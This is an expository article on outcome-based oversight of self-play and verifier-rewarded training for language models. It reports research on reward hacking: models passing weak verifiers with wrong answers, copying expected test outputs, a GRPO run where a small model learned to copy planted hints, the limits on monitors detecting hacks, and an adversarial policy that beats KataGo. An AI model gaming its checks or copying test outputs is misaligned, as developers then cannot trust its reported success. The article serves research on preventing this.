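# Outcome-based oversight of self-play training for language models

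## Self-play, outcome checks and acceptable strategies

In self-play, an AI system trains with a copy or an earlier version of itself, which serves as its opponent, its standard of comparison or the source of its problems. The method became famous through board games, and since 2024 researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its main attraction is that it needs little human labour. In some versions, nobody has to write example solutions, or even the problems.

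Developers still need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. They usually rely on an outcome check, which tests only the final result, such as an answer or a win, and not how the system reached it. Outcome checks are easy to run and hard to dispute. But a system can reach a good result in a way its developers would reject if they saw it, and it is unclear how often an outcome check passes such a case.

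### Learning from wins and losses

Self-play usually uses reinforcement learning. A program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Supervised learning trains a program to copy examples, usually human ones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human examples are expensive and may limit performance. Reinforcement learning has no such limit in principle, but it depends heavily on the reward, because nobody shows the program what a good action looks like.

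Their program, AlphaGo Zero, is the standard example of self-play. DeepMind, the company that built it, published the work in 2017. The program starts as a neural network with random settings. Given a Go position, the network outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and this search yields a better set of move probabilities, *π*. The program plays both sides to the end of the game. The rules of Go then determine the winner, *z*, which counts as +1 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make this quantity small:

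$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term in *z* and *v* is the gap between the actual and the predicted winner. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last one keeps the parameters from growing too large. The program's own search produces the move probabilities in *π*, so wins and losses, recorded in *z*, are the only external evidence of whether it is playing well.

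After 4.9 million games of self-play in about three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the result to freedom from the limits of human knowledge. A comparison by Silver and colleagues offers some support for this. They trained a second network on human expert games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

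Ladders, capturing sequences that can stretch across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in the same training run. A rising win rate does not reveal this kind of gap.

### Outcome and process supervision

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, define outcome supervision as feedback on a final result and process supervision as feedback on each intermediate step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision so that a learner may observe every intermediate state of an attempt but receives no labels for whether each step was correct. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) draws the same distinction in terms of reward, with outcome supervision revealing only the total for a complete attempt and process supervision revealing the reward for each step.

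Suppose a ten-step calculation goes wrong at step four, and a second mistake at step seven happens to cancel the first. Outcome supervision gives the attempt full credit, while process supervision marks step four as an error.

Process supervision takes far more work, though, because a human expert has to evaluate every step or a formal program has to check every inference. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, whereas a program could compare the final answers with a key with almost no computation. *The Critical Horizon* defines one intermediate arrangement, in which the learner receives a label only every *k* steps.

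MuZero, a later DeepMind program, shows how capable a system can become when trained on outcomes alone, even though its parts need not mean anything to a human reader. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three components. The first turns the board into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state. The third uses a hidden state to predict promising moves and the likely winner.

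Training adjusts all three components together, solely to predict moves, winners and rewards accurately. The hidden states therefore need not correspond to board positions, even though this setup looks like a small internal model of the game. The designers write that a hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero still matched the strength of AlphaZero, a related program to which DeepMind had supplied the rules. In a 2022 essay, the research organisation Ought used MuZero as its example of an outcome-based system. The essay favours process supervision, partly because nobody can game an outcome measure that training does not use.

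The parts need not be readable, but sometimes they are. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero models together with a decoder, an extra network that tries to reconstruct the board from the hidden state. In Go on a 9×9 board, the decoder recovered the stones accurately for positions typical of late training. It did worse on unfamiliar positions, and its reconstructions blurred when the program simulated 20 moves ahead. The hidden state therefore had readable content, but the researchers had to add a training term to recover it.

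### Verifiable rewards

For a language model, the nearest thing to the rules of Go is a verifier, a program that performs an outcome check, for example by running code or comparing an answer with a reference. Where no such program exists, developers may instead use a judge, a language model that accepts or rejects the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's result for the final answer as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name. On grade-school maths problems, its verifier extracts the last number in the model's response and compares it with the known answer. The reward is 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise.

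Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the objective of RLVR as

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(y, y^*)\,\right]$$

Here *x* is a problem and *y\** is its reference answer, both from a dataset *D*. The model *π*, with parameters *θ*, produces an answer *y*, and *r* is the reward for that answer. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an expected value, here the average reward over the problems and the answers sampled from the model. The goal of training is to maximize this average.

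The formula does not score the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model usually writes before its answer, so RLVR leaves the model free to write anything there. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes this as a deliberate choice. DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and put no constraints on the content of the reasoning. A second reward, with the same weight, covered only the format, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

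Training still changes the chain of thought, but only through the reward for the answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same reward, for instance +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if not. A mistake halfway through a successful response therefore receives the same reward as the step that corrected it.

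RLVR is appealing largely because it might prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The usual alternative to a verifier is a reward model, a neural network that learns to score responses, and a language model can learn to exploit errors in those scores. DeepSeek's developers therefore didn't use reward models in reasoning training. They used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

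*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. This seems too strong. It may be hard to fake a successful compile or a passed test, but a program can compile and pass its tests without doing what its user wanted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more careful and lists one remaining failure, in which a solution passes verification without being correct, for example because the tests are weak.

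*Tulu 3* had already reported a milder problem. When its developers let the model drift further from its starting point, average scores across their benchmarks typically fell. Training on a verified reward can therefore make a model worse overall even if the model doesn't cheat.

### Self-play with language models

Self-play for language models has taken three main forms since 2024.

- **Self-play fine-tuning.** An earlier version of the model answers prompts for which good reference answers already exist, and training teaches the new version to favour the reference answers over its predecessor's. The new version then becomes the predecessor for the next round, so the opponent improves along with the player.
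- **Self-generated problems with a verifier.** One model takes two roles, writing problems as the proposer and answering them as the solver. In Zhao and colleagues' system the problems concern short programs, and running Python code both validates the problems and checks the answers.
- **Adversarial language games.** Copies of a model compete in conversation, for example with one player trying to lure the other into saying a secret word. The rules decide who won, and the win or loss becomes the reward, much as in Go.

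### What makes a strategy acceptable

A strategy, meaning a way of reaching results, is acceptable if it does the intended task, still works on inputs and against opponents from outside training, and stays within permitted conduct.

Go suits outcome checks unusually well. The task is to win and the rules define winning, so a program that wins has done the task. It has also done so by permitted means, because it can only make legal moves. But a win doesn't establish that the strategy would work against other opponents. In self-play, it shows only that the program beat a version of itself. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero against outside opponents. After a longer training run, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, a strong version that used human data, by 89 games to 11. But those tests also covered only particular opponents, and researchers later found ways to beat very strong Go programs by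 exploiting their weaknesses.

A correct answer from a language model does not establish that the model solved the problem. If the answer to a maths problem is 14, the model may have derived it, remembered it from a near-identical problem, guessed it, or made two mistakes that cancelled out, and the verifier accepts 14 in every case. That is fine if the task was only to produce the number, but usually the task was to solve the problem.

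Passing an outcome check also doesn't show whether the method will work on the next problem. This is harder to judge when the model writes its own problems, because success on them may not carry over to problems that people write.

Go and language model tasks probably differ most in what conduct is permitted. A Go program has only a board and stones to work with, while a language model writing code may have files, tools and a network connection. If it opens the test file and copies the expected outputs into its program, the program passes. Problems can also appear in a model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that one of their models, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, occasionally wrote chains of thought that they found concerning. Their reward depended on answers and formatting, so it did not penalize such passages.

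### False positives

A false positive is a result that the outcome check accepts even though the result is wrong or the strategy behind it should be rejected. Lightman and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. Even a fairly good check can accept a surprising number of wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 200 right. The check accepts all 200 correct answers and 10% of the 800 wrong ones, or 80, for a total of 280. A developer who looks only at the pass rate would put the model's accuracy at 28% when it is 20%. If each accepted answer earns the same reward, 29% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

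The error rate of the check does not determine this share by itself. If the model is right with probability *p* and the check accepts wrong answers at a rate *f*, the share of wrong answers among those accepted is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

If *f* stays at 10% and the model gets 800 of the 1,000 problems right, the check accepts 820 answers, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong. If the model gets only 20 right, the check accepts 118 answers, of which 98 (83%) are wrong. So a check that does little harm on easy problems is close to useless on very hard ones. This matters for self-play because a proposer may have an incentive to write hard problems. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, reward their proposer more the less often the solver succeeds, and give it nothing if the solver never does. Their Python check may well accept far fewer than 10% of wrong answers, but a verifier that accepts more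 of them would be least reliable on the hard problems that such a proposer is rewarded for writing.

The example has so far treated all 200 correct answers as sound. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested that assumption by asking people to mark the reasoning steps behind 200 correct answers from each of their models. For a model trained on final answers, with no human-written solutions beyond five examples in its prompt, 12.4% of the correct answers had at least one wrong step. For a model trained with feedback on steps, the figure was 3.8%. The starting point also mattered, since the rate was 3.7% for a model that imitated human-written solutions before training on final answers.

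Applying the 12.4% rate to the example, purely as an illustration, would turn about 25 of the 200 correct answers into false positives. False positives would then make up 105 of the 280 accepted answers, or 37.5%. The rate is uncertain, however. It falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked one, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

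## Theory: what a win or a correct answer can prove

Self-play has its strongest theoretical guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, such as Go and rock-paper-scissors, where whatever one player gains the other loses.

### The minimax guarantee

Suppose each player has a finite list of options and chooses among them at random, the first player with probabilities *x* and the second with probabilities *y*. If a table *A* holds the first player's payoff for every pair of options, that player's average payoff is $x^{\top} A y$. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem:

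$$\max_x \min_y \, x^{\top} A y = \min_y \max_x \, x^{\top} A y = v$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy, and the opponent sees it and makes the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Both orders give the same number *v*, the value of the game, so a player who has chosen the right probabilities can announce them in advance without being at a disadvantage. Two strategies that secure *v* for their respective players form an equilibrium.

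Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy falls short of this, when the opponent replies as well as possible:

$$\text{expl}(x) = v - \min_y \, x^{\top} A y$$

If a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. A player that instead chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25% averages 0 against a copy of itself, because both sides have the same chances. But an opponent that always plays paper beats this player half the time and loses to it a quarter of the time, so the player averages 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 a round. Rock and scissors are worse replies for the opponent, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

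In a symmetric zero-sum game, every strategy averages 0 against a copy of itself, so more games against the copy would never reveal that a strategy is exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock averages 0 against itself but loses every game to paper, which gives it an exploitability of 1.

Comparing a player with its earlier versions can be just as misleading. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 can learn to play paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, but version 4 is identical to version 1.

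Self-play can still find an unexploitable strategy under certain conditions. The usual proof relies on regret, the extra payoff per round that a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, given what the opponent actually did. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the two players' average strategies over many rounds, and *u* the first player's average payoff. If the players' regrets are at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, then

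$$\max_x \, x^{\top} A \bar{y} \le u + \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \min_y \, \bar{x}^{\top} A y \ge u - \varepsilon_2$$

Subtracting removes *u*:

$$\max_x \, x^{\top} A \bar{y} - \min_y \, \bar{x}^{\top} A y \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

The left side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. Several learning rules drive regret towards zero. If both players use such a rule, the exploitability of their average strategies must also go to zero.

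The guarantee applies to the averages, and the latest version may be much worse. In the cycle above, the versions together play each move a third of the time, which is the equilibrium, so a developer who picked one of them at random for each round would have an unexploitable player. The newest version alone always plays the same move and loses every round to anyone who knows that move.

Go has two players and zero-sum payoffs, but no practical training run makes regret vanish over all possible strategies. A network learns mostly from positions that arise in its own games, so it may play badly in positions that those games rarely reach. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular Go program is hard to exploit, so researchers have measured how exploitable such programs are.

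### Other games

The guarantee fails when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each keeps left or right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Two copies of a model that train together may settle on the left and score 1 every time, but the same strategy scores 0 with a driver who has learned to keep right.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an expected payoff of at least *v*, the value of the game, against every opponent. This guarantee doesn't extend to the driving game, where two drivers each choose a side of the road and keeping left is the best reply only to a partner who also keeps left. It doesn't extend to negotiation games either, since both sides can gain from a deal. Adding a third player also removes the guarantee, even when payoffs still sum to zero, because two players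 may coordinate against the third.

Self-play on self-generated problems is not zero-sum. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, the proposer and solver can both receive a reward for one problem and both receive none for another, so the minimax guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the payoff that the game awards. In Go that is harmless, because winning is the task. If the payoff were a verifier's verdict, an unexploitable player would pass the verifier at least as often as guaranteed, whatever its opponent did, but its answers could still be wrong.

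### When two rewards cannot conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a measured reward could lower the true one. They compare policies, the term in reinforcement learning for complete rules for choosing actions. A language model's policy consists of the probabilities that it gives to possible responses. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy *π* under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its average under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies *π* and *π′* for which

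$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from *π* to *π′* raises one reward and lowers the other, but the definition does not require that a training procedure make that switch.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the measured reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. If the measured reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 point and the other two rooms at 2.

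Small changes in the true values can also make a measure hackable. A measure that gives 1 point per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, the measure is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, roughly one in which action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them ranks all the policies as equal.

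The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, each reward function has a constant slope over the space of points. When two reward functions slope in different directions, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that already score near the maximum, or among almost deterministic ones, because both sets contain open regions, where small steps in every direction are possible.

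If a verifier accepts even one wrong answer, a policy can raise its pass rate while becoming less correct. Suppose one policy answers correctly in 50% of attempts and fails the check in the rest. Another answers correctly in 40% of attempts and gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts in 50%. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the pass rate from 50% to 90% and lowers correctness from 50% to 40%.

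Skalse and colleagues claimed that when there are only finitely many policies to choose from, a useful unhackable measure that differs from the true reward always exists as long as at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. Two policies are not enough, because a measure that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking, and so adds nothing new, or reverses it. The finite case is of little help for language models, because training adjusts their response probabilities continuously.

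Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a policy with a low measured reward and a high true reward as a problem, even if training would never find it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that would have to solve climate change on the way. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The theorem shows that a bad direction exists, but it does not show how often training takes it. It would be more practical to require a bound on how far a judge's verdicts can depart from the truth.

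### What a verifier's feedback can reveal

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study when training does take that direction. They sort responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, which they call hacks, and rejected ones. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and that the verifier and the supply of problems stay fixed. If the model gives correct responses with probability $p_G$ and hacks with probability $p_H$, the pass rate is $p = p_G + p_H$ and the hacked share of accepted responses is $q = p_H / p$.

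RLVR raises *p*, and nothing in that objective favours correct responses over hacks. Correctness equals $p(1-q)$, so it falls when

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the model passes more often. Moya and colleagues prove that the pass rate rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. The proof assumes idealized training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

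They also derive when the hacked share grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses. Write $a = s_H - s_G$ for the gap between the hacked and correct directions, and $b = s_G - s_N$ for the gap between the correct and rejected ones. Hacks then make up a growing part of the accepted responses exactly when

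$$a^{\top} b + q\,\lVert a \rVert^2 > 0$$

The left-hand term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. For instance, correct answers might differ from rejected ones in getting the last line right, and a shortcut might get that line right even more reliably. The term can also be negative, which restrains hacking. The term with *q* is never negative, and it grows as hacks make up more of what the verifier accepts. Hacking can therefore lead to more hacking, because the model trains on its own responses.

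In simulations with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, the initial hacked share affected whether correctness rose or fell. All runs began with a pass rate of two thirds. With an initial hacked share of 50%, correctness fell throughout. With 30% it rose and then fell, and with 10% it rose together with the pass rate for the whole recorded run. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also determine whether correctness fell. Even an exact false-positive rate is therefore not enough on its own to predict whether training will do harm.

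The developer also cannot tell from the training data which accepted responses are correct. Suppose the verifier has accepted 100 responses, of which 60 are correct and 40 are hacks. If the 40 were correct and the 60 were hacks instead, the verifier would still accept all 100, so the model would receive the same rewards, make the same updates and go on to write the same responses.

Moya and colleagues use this swap, and a similar comparison with a world in which every accepted response is correct, to prove three limits on any method that uses only the training record. The limits hold even if the record includes every response, verdict and gradient.

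- **Detection.** A monitor that looks for hacks raises the alarm exactly as often when hacks exist as it would in a world with the same verdicts and no hacks.
- **Identification.** For any accepted response, there is a possible assignment of correct labels under which the monitor is wrong at least half the time, even if it knows that hacks exist.
- **Control.** No adjustment to training can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct responses, because an adjustment that removes hacks in one world removes correct responses in the other.

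These results are close to truisms, because if correctness never enters the training process, that process can't contain evidence of it. But they rule out some tempting remedies, such as looking for suspicious patterns in the reward curve. They also apply to the common penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, which limits how much the probability of hacks can change but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

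The limits rule out a guarantee that holds for every conceivable assignment of correct labels, but some monitors may still work. For example, a programmer who reads an accepted program and sees that it only lists the expected outputs is using knowledge of the task that the verdicts do not contain, and that knowledge rules out many of the assignments.

Self-play with a proposer doesn't quite fit this theory because the proposer changes the supply of problems during training. The growth conditions therefore don't carry over directly. The limits on detection probably still apply if the proposer also learns only from verdicts, since it then adds no information about correctness.

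### Audits and the 12-digit experiment

Moya and colleagues propose supplying the missing information through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted response is truly correct. A developer can use the hacks found in these audits to estimate the direction of parameter change that makes hacks more likely, then push training the opposite way. But correct responses depend on the same parameters, so this can make them less likely too.

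Their remedy is to remove from the push any component that would change the pass rate. If the pass rate keeps growing at the same speed and hacks become rarer than they would have been, correct responses have to make up the difference. When the push outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward, hacks decline and correct responses increase. They also bound the hacked share after training time *t*:

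$$q(t) \le \frac{D}{4r} + \left(q(0) - \frac{D}{4r}\right) e^{-rt}$$

Here *r* is the size of the correction multiplied by a measure of how effectively it acts on hacks, and *D* is an upper limit on the pressure towards hacking. The initial hacked share fades, but constant pressure can sustain a hacked share of up to $D/(4r)$.

This bound requires accurate audits that cover every hack the model might produce, and a correction that stays effective throughout. Partial audits can work if the hacks they find resemble those they miss, which random selection makes more likely. If a developer audits a random quarter of accepted responses and counts each hack found four times, the estimated number of hacks is right on average, though it may be noisy in any one batch. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of responses that have no chance of being audited.

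The paper tests this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with an artificial task. Each prompt gives six digits to convert and a rule that replaces the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The correct answer always has 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair. Of the 1,024 possible answers that pass, 1,023 are wrong.

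Each prompt also contains a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so a model that copies the hint will pass. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Each run used only 320 responses. The table gives average results on test prompts over five runs from one of the two starting mixtures.

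| Training | Passes the verifier | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited at random | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Ordinary GRPO succeeded almost completely on the only measure available to the verifier, but correctness fell in all five runs. With the other starting mixture, correctness also fell, from 31.2% to 0.5%. Randomly auditing a quarter of accepted responses preserved most of the benefit of full auditing, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of about 293.

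The step that protects the pass rate mattered less than the audits. With full auditing, the simpler correction without that step ended at 98.4% correct. The more elaborate version improved faster, reaching 85.0% after five rounds on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

The experiment shows how quickly a flawed check can turn a partly competent model into an almost useless one once a shortcut is in place. It doesn't show how often models discover shortcuts by themselves. The researchers taught the model to copy the hint and put a hint in every prompt, so hacks already made up 56% of accepted responses when reinforcement learning began. The audits were also unusually easy to run, because a program could compute the right answer. A developer with an easy and perfect audit would normally use it as the verifier.

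### The case that outcomes suffice

If the outcome measure is right, feedback on individual steps may add less than one would expect. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie compare how much data a learner needs with outcome supervision and with step-by-step supervision. They find that outcome supervision requires no more data, apart from factors that grow moderately with the number of steps.

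Their method turns outcome data into step data. The learner has *n* recorded attempts of *H* steps each, and knows only the total reward of each attempt. It searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then uses this estimate $\hat{r}$ to fill in the missing step rewards in fresh data and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the predicted reward of any policy *π* satisfies

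$$\left|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage term *C* is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often *π* takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did. Halving the error requires four times as much data. If *C* stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same error.

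Errors in the estimated step rewards do not defeat this method when they cancel in the totals. Suppose an attempt can begin with A or B, always reaches the same midpoint, and can end with C or D. The learner has seen the totals for A–C, A–D and B–C, and its estimates match them. If its estimate for A is too high by 1, its estimates for C and D must both be too low by 1, so its estimate for B must be too high by 1. Its estimated total for the unseen pair B–D is therefore correct. The totals still don't determine how credit divides between the two halves, but no choice between policies depends on that division.

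The theorem requires the recorded outcome to equal the sum of the true step rewards, the true reward function to be among the candidates, and *C* to be finite and preferably small. The example also depends on different beginnings leading to the same midpoint.

Language models usually lack that last feature. When a model writes token by token, the state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges, in its discussion of a related training method, that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of complete attempts, which can be exponentially more demanding. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 tokens in a particular response, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole response. The bound then guarantees little, although outcome supervision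 may still be no worse than process supervision, which needs coverage too.

The theorem also does not cover a flawed verifier, because it assumes the recorded outcome is correct. In the 12-digit task, the totals would show that copying the hint earns full reward, so the fitted step rewards would credit the final pair and not the other ten digits. More data would make the learner more certain of those step rewards.

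An answer key causes a similar problem when the steps matter. If each correct step in the earlier ten-step calculation is worth one point, the two cancelling mistakes bring the true total to 8. Checking only the final answer gives full marks, so it doesn't supply the outcome that the theorem requires.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also analyses a popular way to get step feedback without human labels. A model finishes the attempt many times from a given step, and the share of successful endings indicates how promising that step was. The analysis supports rewarding a step's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the model's average choice at that point. Rewarding the success rate itself can lead to a worse policy. With either reward, the verifier still determines which endings count as successes, so in the 12-digit task a step towards copying the hint would score highly.

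### Gaming and predictability

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, 2022) argues that better outcome measures could not solve the problem in the long run. Nobody can write down an objective such as avoiding all side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers therefore use proxies, which do not fully separate what is good from what only seems good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into scoring well on these proxies. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is an easier way to get a high score than doing the task, some system will eventually take the easier way.

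One alternative to judging a long task by its outcome is to divide it into parts that people understand and judge whether each part does its job properly. Engineers had not watched many similar telescopes unfold, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. This approach would also help with tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, where nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on.

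The argument rests mainly on three claims: no practical measure is free of errors, training keeps optimizing against the measure, and gaming it eventually becomes both possible and easier than honest work. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports the claim that almost any error makes gaming possible. It is less certain that systems will eventually exploit these errors. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose throughout the recorded run when hacks started out rare, although the set of responses was fixed and no system grew more capable.

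The proposed alternative depends on whether people can divide important tasks into parts they can check, and whether developers will keep those parts separate. Ought admits that developers have an incentive not to, because they can nearly always improve a modular system's score by training all its parts together on the final result. The parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end have already outperformed systems with human-designed structure.

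In a comment on the essay, one reader questioned whether modular systems are easier to understand. The reader argued that knowing what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, may make its behaviour and failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both kinds of system can fail on inputs chosen by an adversary, but searching for such inputs automatically is probably easier with a trained system. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome than designing and checking complicated modules.

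The 12-digit experiment partly supports this. Anyone who knew the verifier checked only the last pair, and that every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair, could have predicted the result without reading the model's reasoning. But a developer who believed the verifier checked all 12 digits would have predicted the opposite. The reply works only if people know what the measure actually rewards, and a false positive is by definition a case where it rewards something they did not intend.

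A search for failures similarly needs a way to recognize them. In Go, the rules provide one. When an opponent trained to beat a fixed program wins, it has found a weakness, so developers can look for exploitable strategies using outcomes alone. A search that used the 12-digit task's own verifier would find prompts on which the model gets the last pair wrong, but it would count every copied hint as a success.

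## Board-game systems: what win rates caught and missed

Any legal win counts in Go, so AlphaGo Zero's 100 straight wins over an earlier champion program showed real playing strength, at least against that opponent. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes it as superhuman at all three when it uses search.

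In McGrath and colleagues' set-up, only 20% of self-play games had to be played to the end. In the other 80%, a player resigned if the network estimated that player's expected score at 5% or less, and the result then depended on the network's estimate rather than the rules of the game.

Researchers usually summarize wins as Elo ratings, with one number for each player. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

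$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 600 Elo points gives an expected win rate of about 97%. Ratings also allow comparisons between players who have never played each other. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used them to estimate the strength of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Another program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. An early version of KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later versions were stronger still. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that the version they studied, using a moderate amount of search, was more than 600 points above the best human player.

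This reasoning assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that broke this assumption.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Researchers kept one version of KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any other player. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its parameters.

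In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict both sides' moves. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves. It started with random network weights and would have lost nearly every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Towards the end, they also let KataGo search further ahead.

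One adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would probably have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, leaving KataGo the winner. Under the computer rules used, the stones stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them.

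KataGo lost under the rules it was supposed to follow. It had trained on variants of those rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style play.

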